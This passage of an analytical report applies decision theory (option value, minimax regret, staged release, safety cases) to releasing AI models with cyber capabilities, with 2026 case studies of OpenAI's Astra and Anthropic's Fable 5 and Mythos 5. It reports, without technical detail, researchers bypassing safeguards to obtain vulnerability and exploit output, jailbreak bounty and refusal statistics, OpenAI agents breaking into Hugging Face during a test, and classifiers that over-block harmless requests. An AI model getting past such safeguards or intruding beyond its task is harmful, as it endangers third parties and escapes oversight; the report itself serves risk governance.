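In the release example so far, the developer chooses once, for a whole year. It could instead start with access it can revoke, watch what people do with it, and then decide whether to go further.

The developer can shut down a service that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights. It can therefore start with a service and publish the weights later, but it can't go back after that. Even shutting down a service doesn't undo everything, since a user who has built a working exploit keeps it after losing the account.

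### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner can develop now or later but can never return to wilderness. If the owner may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn will recommend development too readily. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

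Economists call the extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the delay offers a chance to learn.

In the release example, the developer can apply this by splitting the year in two. Half a year of vetted access is worth 35, and half a year of open access is worth 50. The developer starts with vetted access and switches to open access at midyear if it has seen nothing alarming. Without an attacker, this plan yields 35 + 50 = 85.

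We assume for now that any attacker is clumsy, so the developer notices the first attempts before one succeeds and withdraws the model. The attacker then does only the 50 of harm it could have done if the developer had withheld the model, and the result is 35 − 50 = −15. If the developer had ignored the attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in the second half.

If the probability of an attacker, *p*, is 3%, the staged release has an expected value of 82, compared with 70 for open access all year and 64 for vetted access all year. A developer that began with vetted access but had to fix its second-half choice in advance could get no more than 64, so the chance to learn is worth 82 − 64 = 18, which is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which captures the net value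 of waiting. The Dixit–Pindyck value in this example is only 82 − 70 = 12, because waiting also means giving up half a year of open access.

Opening at once beats the staged release only if *p* is below about 1.7%. When the developer had to choose for the whole year, open access was the best option up to 3.75%. If *p* is between those two figures, a developer that ignores the chance to learn will open too early.

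### Three kinds of attacker

Unlike option value in this form, minimax regret doesn't require a value for *p*, but its answer depends on how the attacker behaves during the trial, and some attackers are careful.

A quick attacker succeeds at the first attempt and does 200 of harm. The developer then withdraws the model, and the result is 35 − 200 = −165. A patient attacker does nothing until the second half. The trial passes without an attack, so the developer opens access. The attacker then uses the best tool available, and the result is 35 + 50 − 1,000 = −915.

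The table takes each kind of attacker separately, alongside the possibility that there is no attacker.

| Attacker | Value of staging if the attacker exists | Largest regret: staging | Largest regret: vetted all year | Largest regret: withholding | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | −15 | 15 | 115 | 100 | Staging |
| Quick | −165 | 115 | 80 | 100 | Vetted all year |
| Patient | −915 | 865 | 80 | 100 | Vetted all year |

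(Open access from the start has a largest regret of at least 850 in every row.)

Staging does very well against a clumsy attacker, but mostly because the developer is willing to withdraw the model. A developer that offered vetted access all year and withdrew it at the first attempt would have a largest regret of 30. Opening at midyear accounts only for the further reduction to 15.

If the attacker is quick, the developer withdraws access too late to prevent the attack and gives up 35 of benefit in the second half of the year. If the developer kept vetted access running after the attack, its largest regret would be 80, the same as for vetted access all year. Withdrawing makes sense only if the developer fears another attack.

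Staging is worse than opening at once if any attacker would wait out the trial, because the trial then delays the benefits without stopping anyone. Staging yields 85 instead of 100 if there is no attacker and −915 instead of −900 if there is one.

Staging could still help against a patient attacker if defenders used the first half of the year to fix their software, as Mozilla did with Firefox. For staging to have a smaller maximum regret than vetted access all year, the fixes would have to reduce the harm of an attack under open access from 1,000 to less than 215. That would be a large reduction for half a year of patching, but the developer would not have to guess which attackers were waiting.

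### What a quiet trial shows

A trial without incidents is evidence against clumsy and quick attackers, but hardly any against patient ones. Let *s* be the share of attackers who would show themselves during the trial. If the trial is quiet, the probability of an attacker falls from *p* to

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Opening for the second half adds 15 of benefit, and 800 of harm if there is still an attacker. Opening therefore has positive expected value only if the remaining probability of an attacker is below about 1.9%. Starting from a *p* of 5%, a quiet trial lowers the probability that far only if at least 64% of attackers would have shown themselves during the trial. If only half would have, the remaining probability is 2.6% and the developer should stay with vetted access.

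Nobody knows *s*, because the developer doesn't see the attackers who wait. If *s* could be zero, a quiet trial does not lower the upper end of the range for *p*. A developer that put *p* between 0 and 9.5% before the trial would still have to allow for 9.5% afterwards. A longer trial might outlast some attackers, who could run out of money or lose interest, but the developer could not count them.

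### Signposts and triggers

Dynamic adaptive planning is a procedure for acting in stages. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Planning*, illustrate it with Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. Planners first state what success would mean, draw up an initial plan, and look for developments that could undermine or improve it. They then choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they will act. Finally, they prepare a response to each trigger.

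One signpost at Schiphol is the number of flights by KLM, the airline that uses it as a hub. If KLM moved 25% of its flights elsewhere, the airport would try to attract other airlines. At 50%, it would convert the terminal for passengers who begin or end their journeys in Amsterdam, and at 80% it would reconsider the whole plan. Other triggers let the airport expand. If the number of people affected by noise fell by 2%, for instance, it would offer airlines more slots. (The numbers are illustrative.)

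The airport would also prepare to build a sixth runway without building it. Construction would start if, for example, there were more than 50 days of crosswinds in each of two successive years. Walker and colleagues call the unbuilt runway a "real option". Unpublished weights are similar, because the developer can prepare to publish them and still wait.

A release plan could have the same parts. The developer would tighten its filters if suspicious requests increased, withdraw access after a confirmed attempt at serious harm, and widen access after good news of a specified kind. Robust decision making could help choose the triggers, since it identifies the conditions under which a plan fails.

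Walker and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring can be expensive, that the plan may cost more than a simpler one if nothing goes wrong, and that politicians may not want to commit themselves in advance. A release has the further difficulty that an attacker who learns what the developer is watching for can avoid doing it until access is open, whereas crosswinds do not depend on what the airport measures.

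### Abandoning the plan midway

A staged plan works only if the developer carries it out, and a developer that follows minimax regret may not. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, illustrate it with a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard. She can study on both days, play on the first and study on the second, or play on both.

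Here are some invented values that fit their example.

| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Play on both days | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The student decides to play first and study on the second day. When that day comes, she can no longer choose to study on both days, so she drops that plan from the comparison. The best possible result with a hard exam is now 4 instead of 9. The largest regret is now 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam.

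The same thing can happen in a release. Suppose the developer faces the patient attacker again, but better safeguards have reduced the harm under vetted access from 200 to 140. The developer also considers a new plan to offer vetted access for half the year and then withdraw it whatever happens.

| Plan | No attacker | Patient attacker | Largest regret at the start | Largest regret at midyear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
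| Open from the start | 100 | −900 | 885 | No longer possible |
| Vetted, then open | 85 | −915 | 900 | 900 |
| Vetted all year | 70 | −70 | 55 | 55 |
| Vetted, then withdrawn | 35 | −15 | 65 | 50 |
| Withholding | 0 | −50 | 100 | No longer possible |

In January the developer plans to offer vetted access all year. In July it withdraws the model, although a quiet first half is just what it expected with or without a patient attacker. The only change is that it can no longer open access from the start, so it no longer counts the benefits of having done so. Customers who relied on the January plan would be right to complain. (If the harm were still 200, the new plan would win from the start, 65 to 115, which is another case of an added option changing the choice.)

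Halpern and Leung show that the developer can avoid this reversal by keeping its forgone options in the comparison. It would then compare 55 with 65 in July, as it did in January, and continue. Some theorists object that it is irrational to care about options that no longer exist. Another problem is that a trial is meant to give the developer new information, and the method guarantees consistency only if the developer learns nothing along the way.

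Once new information arrives, the developer's set of probabilities must meet further conditions. The main one, rectangularity, requires that any probability in the set for what the developer will observe can be combined with any in the set for what comes next. This can greatly enlarge the set. Suppose *p* is at most 9.5% and the share of attackers who show themselves is unknown. The chance of an alarm could be 9.5%, if every attacker shows up early, and the chance of an attacker after a quiet trial could also be 9.5%, if none does. Combining the two gives a total of about 18%, nearly twice the original limit. Halpern and Leung note that rectangularity often fails in practice.

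### Refusing to look

Maxmin expected utility, which judges an option by the worst probability in the set, has a similar problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, criticise it and related rules but do not discuss minimax regret. In one of their examples, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The rule favours a bet on "red or yellow", which wins with a probability of two-thirds, over a bet on "black or yellow", which might win with a probability of only one-third.

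Now someone offers to tell the player, before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the rule favours the second bet, because there may be no red balls, and then the first bet would have no chance. She can foresee that the answer will make her abandon the bet she prefers, so she would rather not hear it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician should be embarrassed to refuse to look at free data. A developer in the same position would run a trial but prefer not to read the monitoring reports.

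In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the player still values the information, but that hearing it takes away her ability to commit to the first bet. She would have no reason to refuse the information if she could bind herself. Otherwise, she should predict her later choices and take them as given when she makes the first one. A developer that expects to withdraw the model in July should therefore rule out the option of vetted access all year when it chooses a plan in January.

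Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the inconsistency often arises because the analyst assumes the decision maker is planning for one particular piece of news. If she thinks she might also hear something else, or nothing, her plan covers those possibilities, and the usual argument against her fails. His argument concerns rules such as maxmin expected utility, so it doesn't defend minimax regret. It does suggest that, before a trial starts, a developer should write down which reports it expects from the trial.

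The most practical reply is to commit to the triggers in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept commitments that influence an opponent or guard against temptation, and object only to those that protect people from their own way of reasoning about uncertainty. A developer's commitment would guard against temptation. Its customers will ask for wider access and its rivals may already offer it, so it will be tempted to interpret an ambiguous report in favour of opening, and a written trigger makes that harder to do.

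The developer should be careful about which triggers it publishes. Promising to withdraw access after a confirmed attempt may discourage attempts, but if the developer promises to open access after six quiet months, a patient attacker learns how long to wait.

### What a trigger should measure

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* looks for signposts that give timely and reliable signals for decisions such as investment in water infrastructure. A trigger for withdrawing a model also needs to be timely and reliable. To be timely, it has to go off between an attacker's first visible attempt and the first success. The developer can test this by paying people to pose as ordinary vetted users and recording how often its staff stop them in time.

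If *d* is the chance of stopping an early attacker in time, staging is worth −15*d* − 165(1 − *d*) on average against that attacker. This is better than the −130 from vetted access all year once *d* is above about 23%, a lower threshold than one might expect. But the test provides no information about attackers who wait.

Reliability matters because a developer that withdraws the model on a false alarm, when there is no attacker, ends with 35 instead of 85. If more than 30% of trials without an attacker gave a false alarm, staging would be worth less on average when there is no attacker than vetted access all year.

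Most alarms will also be false if attackers are rare. If 1% of trials involve an attacker, and a trigger goes off in 90% of those trials and 5% of the others, only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. A series of responses, like Schiphol's, suits such a trigger better than immediate withdrawal. The developer could suspend the account and investigate, then withdraw the model if the investigation confirmed an attempted attack.

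The trigger for opening access should be something that attackers can't fake by staying quiet. One candidate is the share of serious flaws the model can find that defenders have already fixed, since those fixes reduce the harm a patient attacker could do. Another is how much the model would add to tools that anyone can already get. If a red team fails to get past the safeguards, that is a good reason to continue vetted access but not to publish the weights, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards.

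## The arguments for deploying and for withholding

Planned triggers help only a developer that has already decided to release something. The arguments for and against releasing it are easier to check as numbered premises, because people who disagree can point to the one they reject. The argument for deploying is as follows.

1. The evidence bounds either the probability of a highly capable attacker or the harm that one could do.
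2. Restricted access caps the loss if such an attacker appears.
3. Withholding has real costs.
4. The rule for comparing the options suits the decision.
5. The developer is therefore justified in releasing the capability under restrictions.

### Testing the argument for deploying

A tight bound on harm can make up for a loose one on attackers. In the release example, minimax regret selects vetted access at any *p* as long as an attack under vetted access does less than 220 of harm. A bound on *p* leaves room for more harm. Suppose *p* is at most 28.5%, the limit after thirty quiet years if AI has at most tripled the rate of attacks. If an attack under vetted access does *H* of harm, the regret of vetted access relative to withholding at that limit is

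$$0.285\,(H - 50) - 70$$

This stays below 100, the largest regret of withholding, until *H* reaches about 650.

Past attacks are a poor guide to the largest possible harm. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, points out that many catastrophic risks have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in American share prices was 50.3%. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the expected largest rise would be about 16%. If losses from cyberattacks behave similarly, a developer that estimates the maximum from ordinary incidents could be wrong by a large factor.

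The claim that restricted access caps the loss could refer to the expected loss or the actual loss. If the 200 of harm under vetted access is an average, as in the info-gap analysis, vetting caps only the expected loss, and the actual outcome could still be 70 − 1,000 = −930. If the analyst treats an attacker getting past vetting as a separate state, vetted access has a regret of 880 in that state, and minimax regret selects withholding.

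To avoid this result, the developer has to average over the chance of getting through. Averaging is reasonable if a red team has measured that chance well, but hard to defend if the figure is a guess. The argument for deploying therefore depends heavily on the quality of the red-teaming.

There is some evidence that withholding has drawbacks. The technology news site TechSpot reports that about 150 organisations received a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model from April 2026, and that users have since reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found. The figure is also better evidence for the limited preview than for a wider release, because the organisations that reported the flaws already had the model.

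### Testing the argument for withholding

The opposing argument has four steps.

1. No credible bound exists on the probability of a highly capable attacker.
2. The harm that such an attacker could do is unacceptable and irreversible.
3. People can tolerate losing the benefits of release.
4. The worst case should therefore govern, and the developer should withhold the capability.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that maximin is reasonable if people have good grounds to distrust any probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options allow. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster cannot determine the choice. Rawls's second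 condition resembles Sunstein's view that maximin is sensible when little is lost by following it.

In the release example, these conditions count more against open access than against vetted access. The worst outcome of open access is −900, which many people would call unacceptable. The worst outcome of vetted access is −130, but withholding can also lead to −50, so anyone who rejects −130 has to explain why −50 is acceptable. Withholding also gives up a possible benefit of 70, which is nearly as large as the difference of 80 between those two outcomes. The conditions support withholding over vetted access if nobody has tested the safeguards properly, because the worst case for vetted access is then −930.

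Phillips-Robins agrees with Friedman that every choice implies a probability, even the choice to do nothing, so policymakers have to estimate one. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to such forced estimates, writing that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the number. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is better estimates. That is good advice when more data are coming, but more data on catastrophic attackers rarely arrive.

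Another of Phillips-Robins's objections applies to Gardiner's condition. If precaution is limited to plausible disasters, someone has to decide how plausible a disaster must be, and that again requires probabilities. A supporter of withholding can answer that a laboratory test is enough to show that a cyberattack is realistic. If a model has broken into well-defended software in a test, an attacker with the same model could presumably do so too. But this standard is easy to meet, so Gardiner's condition would exclude few of the scenarios a worried analyst might list.

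The premise about tolerable losses is weakest for cybersecurity. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major safety problem. Maximin would reject the drug, and the patients it could have saved would not consider that loss tolerable. People who defend software are in a similar position because they need much the same tool as the attackers. The premise is more plausible for a capability with few honest users, such as help making a particular pathogen more dangerous. The argument for withholding may therefore succeed for some biological capabilities but fail for most cyber ones.

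### Whether others already offer the capability

Both arguments depend on how much harm attackers could do without the release. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to this baseline. In the release example, the baseline is 50, the harm under withholding. If a rival's model raised the baseline above 130 while the harm under vetted access stayed at 200, vetted access would do better than withholding whether or not there was an attacker.

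A developer can test some claims about marginal risk. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat this test, but it covers only one bypass. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so by its own account the marginal risk of releasing the model without safeguards could be large.

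Comparing each release with the last one can also hide a large total increase in potential harm. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model lets an attacker do 100 more units of harm than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 100, but together they added 1,000. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards, and calls this a relaxation of commitments that does nothing to improve mitigation. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next year also can't count it as part of today's baseline, because defenders could use the year to fix their software.

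### Benefits and deaths on one scale

The release example measures benefits and harms in the same units. Suppose an attack under vetted access destroys property worth 100 units and kills 1,000 people. If each death counts as 0.1 units, the total is 200, and minimax regret selects vetted access. If each death counts as more than 0.12 units, the total exceeds 220, and the rule selects withholding. The decision then depends on the value assigned to each death, which has nothing to do with attackers or safeguards.

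Phillips-Robins defends using a common scale but doesn't trust it completely. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction outweighs any benefit below $600 million, and a higher estimate would let even a tiny chance dominate the decision. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with a numerical analysis and then also make a convincing case in words.

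Some people think no exchange rate between deaths and convenience is defensible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists economic damage, physical harm, loss of trust and violations of rights as risks that may have no common measure. It leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. A developer could avoid the exchange rate by setting a separate limit on expected deaths and comparing benefits only among the options that meet it. The result would then depend on the limit, just as the result of an info-gap analysis depends on its requirements.

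### Who bears the regret

A single table of payoffs also does not show who gains and who loses. The next table divides the payoffs of the release example among the developer, users and the public, using invented shares. Without an attacker, the developer gains 40 and users gain 60 under open access, compared with 25 and 45 under vetted access. If there is an attack, the developer loses 30 under open access and 20 under vetted access, and the public bears the rest of the harm.

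| Group | Largest regret: open | Largest regret: vetted | Largest regret: withholding | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 15 | 40 | Open access |
| Users | 0 | 15 | 60 | Open access |
| Public | 920 | 130 | 0 | Withholding |
| All together | 850 | 80 | 100 | Vetted access |

Vetted access is the minimax regret choice for all three groups together, but no group would choose it for itself. The developer prefers open access even if there is an attacker, because it loses only 30 of the 1,000 in harm. Users and the public overlap, but even as a single group they would choose withholding, because their largest regret is 60 for withholding and 85 for vetted access.

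The developer could reduce the conflict by bearing more of the harm, for instance through liability or compulsory insurance. But it can pay only up to the value of the company and its insurance, and a catastrophe could cost far more. The public also has no say in the release unless a government acts for it. A developer that reports only the bottom row is assuming that a gain to its customers can make up for a risk to strangers.

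### Who chooses the rule

In the release example, expected value with *p* at 2% selects open access, minimax regret selects vetted access, and maximin selects withholding. A developer can therefore look for a rule that supports the option it already prefers, and so can a critic who wants the model withheld. They may not need to change rules, because they can alter the set of options under minimax regret, the requirement under info-gap robustness, or the range of futures under robust satisficing.

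Phillips-Robins quotes the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who think that under deep uncertainty it is equally rational to use maximin or to choose the option with the best possible outcome. They call the choice between the two rules "rationally arbitrary". If they are right, no one can use decision theory to object when a developer adopts whichever rule suits its business.

Developers have a motive to choose what is convenient for them. Mengesha argues that private returns depend on speed and market share, while the returns to society depend more on resilience. Companies also resist fixed triggers, because vagueness strengthens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. These motives make it hard to tell whether a developer's choice is sound or self-serving, though they don't make the choice wrong.

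Recording the decision rule before the test results arrive would make it harder for a developer to choose a rule for the answer it gives, but wouldn't prevent it, since anyone who roughly knows the payoffs can predict what each rule will recommend. It would be better for a regulator or an independent board to set one rule for every developer, which would also keep companies from competing by adopting laxer rules. Until then, a developer can show what several rules recommend and explain why it followed the one it did.

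### What a safety case would have to state

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues estimates how much risk a safeguarded assistant adds. A developer would have to state more than that estimate to justify a choice when nobody trusts the probabilities. The entries in this table come from the invented example.

| Item | Entry for the release example |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Open access, vetted access, staged release, withholding |
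| Attacker types | Committed, opportunist, deterred only by withholding, patient |
| Set of probabilities | *p* from 0 to 28.5%, assuming AI has at most tripled the rate of attacks |
| Severity cap | At most 1,000 of harm from a successful attack, with the reasons for that limit |
| Rule chosen beforehand | Minimax regret over the range of *p* |
| Results under rival rules | Maximin: withholding. Maxmin expected utility: vetted access. Expected value: open access if *p* is 2%, vetted access if it is 5% |
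| Evidence that would reverse the decision | A red team gets past the safeguards too often |

The last entry needs a numerical threshold, which depends on the decision rule. With *p* at most 28.5%, and ignoring staged release, minimax regret switches from vetted access to withholding once an attacker's chance of getting through exceeds about 65%. Maxmin expected utility switches at about 30%. If the red team reported 40%, the developer would continue vetted access under minimax regret but withdraw it under maxmin expected utility. A developer that had not recorded its rule beforehand could pick one after seeing the result.

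Even a complete safety case could mislead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases suit mature technologies and can't rule out unknown risks, so they may create a false sense of safety. The list of attacker types has the same weakness because it contains only the types that somebody thought of.

### The EU safety margin

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code commit to specifying which risks they will accept and to deciding on that basis whether to proceed.

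Developers also have to leave a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the margin should allow for a model that improves after the assessment, tests that miss some of what it can do, and people who bypass or disable the safeguards. The review finds that developers often don't include one.

The margin resembles info-gap robustness. Suppose a developer will accept an expected harm of 20 and estimates that *p* is 1% and that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through. If a successful attack causes 1,000 of harm, the expected harm is 2, so the margin is a factor of ten. If both estimates were three times too low, the expected harm would be 18, still within the limit.

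But the margin applies to the risk of the release under assessment. A developer can meet it without comparing that release with a narrower one or estimating the losses from withholding. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says that developers must quantify the margin and weigh it against criteria set in advance. Yet the code also accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", and it is unclear how a developer would quantify a margin between those two levels.

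### Assessing what the decision maker understands

A developer could fill in every item in the table without its executives understanding any of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is increasingly likely, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write documents that look coherent. They want decision makers to show that they understand the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe.

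Their method uses two documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the argument holds together, how it connects to evidence, whether it agrees with outside sources, and which of its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision maker claims to understand all this well enough to decide, and lists what they do not understand. Tests of their ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise would support the claim.

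The robust methods could supply some of the evidence. For example, treating *p* as a single number is a simplification, but it is true enough if every value in its range leads to the same choice. An executive who understands minimax regret should also be able to predict that adding an option could change the recommendation.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They designed tests for decision makers but have not yet given them to anyone. The method also can't remove a conflict of interest, because an executive can fully understand a rule and still choose it for the wrong reasons.

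### OpenAI's limits on Astra

Two decisions from 2026 show how far practice is from such a safety case. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This precaution was based on what the model could do and required no estimate of who might misuse it.

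By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It also judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the standard in its framework. The public would get the model, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

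OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a working demonstration of an exploit with the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with that access, it fully completes only 3.5% of a test set of arbitrary cyber requests. The restrictions therefore make a large difference to attackers and to defenders without special access. A stolen Daybreak Blue account would be valuable to an attacker, so OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires extra account security from individual members.

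The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might still stop it.

The evidence on severity is mixed too. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12. The security company Irregular, which also tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer would probably set a lower severity cap based on Irregular's result than on OpenAI's.

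OpenAI's threat model includes three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the international financial system. It covers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money they need. It includes no estimate of how many such attackers exist or how likely they are to act.

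Withdrawing access in time could also be difficult. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI has since added monitoring. But a week would be far too long if the plan is to close an account after the first sign of an attack.

### One model at two safeguard levels

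Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has automated classifiers that send a weaker model all requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity safeguards.

An attacker could try either version, or both. In an invented example, an attacker has a 15% chance of getting past Fable's safeguards and a 6% chance of getting hold of a Mythos account. If the two are independent, an attacker who tries both will succeed about 20% of the time. A safety case for the whole release therefore has to cover both routes, even if each looks safe enough alone.

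In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release this level of capability to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". By June it considered them strong enough. Its main evidence was a bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The calculation used earlier for quiet years also applies here. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, the 95% upper limit on that chance after 1,000 hours without a success is about 0.3%. An equally skilled group could then have up to a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in another 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief test.

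Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This is sensible against ordinary crime, but a highly capable attacker might need to use a jailbreak only once.

Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin", but more narrowly than the EU code does. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This may reduce an attacker's chance of success, but it is not a margin on the overall risk. It also inconveniences users, and Anthropic says it accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner. The classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though presumably a much larger share of those involving security work or biology.

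Three days after the launch, the US government learned of Amazon's bypass and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

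This shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. But the withdrawal did not follow from a trigger set in advance, and Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easily someone could discover them or turn them into an attack. A score at which the developer must suspend access would make a useful trigger. So far, Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations at once for the most severe class.

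### What a robust method would have required

The table compares the items of a robust safety case with Anthropic's two announcements and OpenAI's published account of its cyber safeguards. Neither company claims to have used minimax regret or a related method.

| Item | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The levels of access it chose | The two versions it chose |
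| Attacker types | Well-resourced actors, smaller operations, users of stolen accounts | People seeking money from cyberattacks, well-resourced groups interested in biology |
| Set of probabilities | None | None |
| Severity cap | Three scenarios, no upper limit | None |
| Rule chosen beforehand | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Safeguards must "reliably prevent misuse" |
| Results under rival rules | None | None |
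| Evidence that would reverse the decision | A general willingness to slow down | A scale for jailbreaks, proposed after the launch |

Both companies set a standard before the release, which limits their freedom to choose a convenient one afterwards. But the standards put no numbers on "sufficiently" and "reliably", and each company judged for itself whether it had met them. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made a recommendation and the leadership decided.

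The most useful addition would have been a comparison with a narrower release. Anthropic could have kept the model within the group that had used the preview since April, and OpenAI could have started with only its testers. Both companies argue in their documents that the safeguards are good enough for a wider release. To use a robust method, they would also have had to estimate what the wider release adds, who gets it, and how much worse it could turn out than the narrower one against each type of attacker.

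They may have done some of this in private. OpenAI describes its published account as a summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep jailbreaks and attack scenarios secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a range of probabilities or the name of a decision rule, which would help an attacker very little.
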